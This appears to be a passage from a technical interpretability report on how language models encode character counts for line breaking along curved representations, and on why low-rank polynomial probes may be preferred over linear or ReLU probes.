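**How attention uses the curve.** An attention head gives each earlier token a score, which is the dot product of a vector from the current token and a vector from the earlier one. Certain heads, which the researchers call boundary heads, compare the character count i at the current token with the line width w at the previous line break. In a simplified version with both quantities on one circle, the head rotates one of them by a fixed offset e, and the score becomes

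score = cos(a(w − i − e))

where a sets how fast the angle grows with the count. The score peaks when exactly e characters remain, whatever the line width. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the vectors for count and width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25 before the head's matrices act on them, and almost 1 afterwards at the right offset.

One attention head is not enough to measure the distance to the edge, because its output is nearly the same with 5 characters left as with 17. The model uses several heads with different offsets, and their outputs add up to a curve that separates all the distances. In the last step, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a linear boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary had an AUC of 0.91.

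Gurnee and colleagues argue that a head couldn't compare character count with line width if both were encoded along a straight line, because it could only multiply them. A count of 70 on an 80-character line would score 5,600, while a count of 100 on a 140-character line would score 14,000, even though the first is 10 characters from the edge and the second is 40.

That argument has a gap. A head can also read a constant from each token and so compute i − w, which rises steadily as the edge approaches. The softmax over attention scores could turn this into a threshold. The researchers' other argument, about resolution, is stronger. To keep 150 counts apart on a line, the network needs either very long vectors or very small gaps. It also rescales its activations before each read, which squeezes long vectors together. On a curve, neighbouring counts can stay apart while the vectors have similar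 lengths.

This case is unusual because a linear probe already works with the obvious target, without relabelling. Kutluozen and colleagues saw a similar effect in their simulation, where an untrained network bent a flat square of inputs into a saddle shape and a linear probe still read both coordinates. A high linear score therefore doesn't show that the activations lie along a line. With other targets, such as the curve's six coordinates, a linear probe can also describe the rest of the shape. The boundary heads use more than one of these dimensions, whichever target we choose.

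In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a similar curve in Llama-3.1-8B, whose weights are public. A linear probe for the count reached an R² of 0.86 at layer 5. The averages formed a rough helix, and three dimensions captured 96.8% of their variance. Removing those three dimensions greatly increased the model's line-breaking errors, while removing three random ones had little or no effect.

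They then trained small additions to the model's weights to move its activations towards a perfect helix, without penalising wrong line breaks. The average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on line breaks. This supports the view that the model uses the count, but it is weaker evidence about the helix, because copying just the improved helix into the original model lowered the error only to 12.9. Much of the gain must therefore come from changes outside the three dimensions they trained.

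Todd and colleagues got a similar result on month questions, this time with the base-10 circles as the training target. Accuracy rose from 36.3% to 73.3%, about as much as with ordinary training, but copying the improved circles into the original model raised its accuracy only to 37.3%. Both experiments leave open whether the shapes researchers describe are the entire code the network uses.

### Which probe to try next

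When linear probes fail on every target in the stated family, researchers usually try a probe with a hidden layer next. It can show that the information is present, but its weights rarely show how the network stores it. A quadratic probe, which multiplies pairs of linear readings, is closer to a linear probe.

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, give a principled reason to choose polynomials. They consider two networks that produce the same output scores for every input, each by applying a matrix to its last hidden vector. If the matrices lose no information and the hidden vectors span all their dimensions, one network's hidden vectors must be an invertible linear transformation of the other's. If the networks also add constants to their scores, the transformation may include a shift, making it affine.

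An affine change of the last hidden vector can therefore leave a network's behaviour unchanged. Lee and Kondor conclude that such a change shouldn't affect what a probe can find either. For any probe that works on the original activations, the same family of probes should contain one that gives identical scores on the transformed ones. Linear probes meet this condition because their weights can be adjusted to compensate for the transformation, but a family that allows only a few chosen products of neurons doesn't. For example, if x₁ = y₁ + y₂ and x₂ = y₁ − y₂, the single product x₁x₂ becomes y₁² − y₂², which contains two different products.

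They also require the family to be simple, meaning that its possible scores form a finite-dimensional linear space. They prove that the only families of continuous functions that satisfy both conditions, apart from the trivial one that always gives zero, are the sets of all polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes with a constant term are the family of degree 1.

A ReLU probe can absorb an affine change of coordinates in its first weight matrix and biases, just as a linear probe can, so the theorem doesn't show that ReLU probes depend on the choice of coordinates. The theorem excludes these probes because adding two of them generally requires twice as many hidden units, so probes of a fixed size don't form a linear space. Requiring a linear space is a condition on simplicity, and a researcher could reasonably prefer a different one.

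A full quadratic probe for Othello-GPT's 512 dimensions would need 131,841 weights for each output. Lee and Kondor therefore recommend low-rank versions, which keep only a few products. With one product, the probe is

score(x) = (v·x + a)(u·x + b) + w·x + k

and has 1,539 weights. It remains in the same family after any affine change. On a task about agreement between tokens, such probes beat linear ones by 16.8 to 20.0 points of AUROC on Pythia language models of several sizes.

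This probe fits the Othello problem exactly, because a disc's colour is the product of its ownership and the turn. If v and u are the directions for ownership and turn, (v·x)(u·x) gives the colour. The probe's factors are linear readings, so they can suggest new targets. They don't always identify those targets uniquely, because ½(m + s)² − 1 equals m × s when m and s are each ±1. Either way, the factors indicate the plane that contains both directions, and splitting the data by context can then separate the two.

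The degree that a target needs depends on the code. The values below follow from the simplified versions of each code in this report.

| Code | Target | Lowest degree that reads it | Target that a linear probe can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership and turn as separate directions | disc colour | 2 | mine or theirs |
| Last digit on a circle | whether the digit is even | 5 | cosine and sine |
| Layered memory, toy model | second token | 3 | discounted counts |
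| Layered memory, toy model | ninth token | 511 | discounted counts |

For the layered memory, the answer changes 3 times along the line of possible hidden states for the second token, 7 times for the third and 511 times for the ninth. A polynomial's degree must be at least the number of changes, so raising the degree is impractical, and a probe that removes one token at a time is far simpler. The affine condition is therefore a reason to try quadratic probes before larger networks, but it doesn't guarantee that a low-degree polynomial will work for every code.

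Polynomial probes need the same controls as other nonlinear probes, with particular care over the weight penalty. Stretching the activations along one direction doesn't change which functions the probes can express, but it does change which of them a penalty on large weights favours. A researcher should therefore put all the dimensions on a comparable scale, or try several penalties, before treating a low score as evidence about the network.
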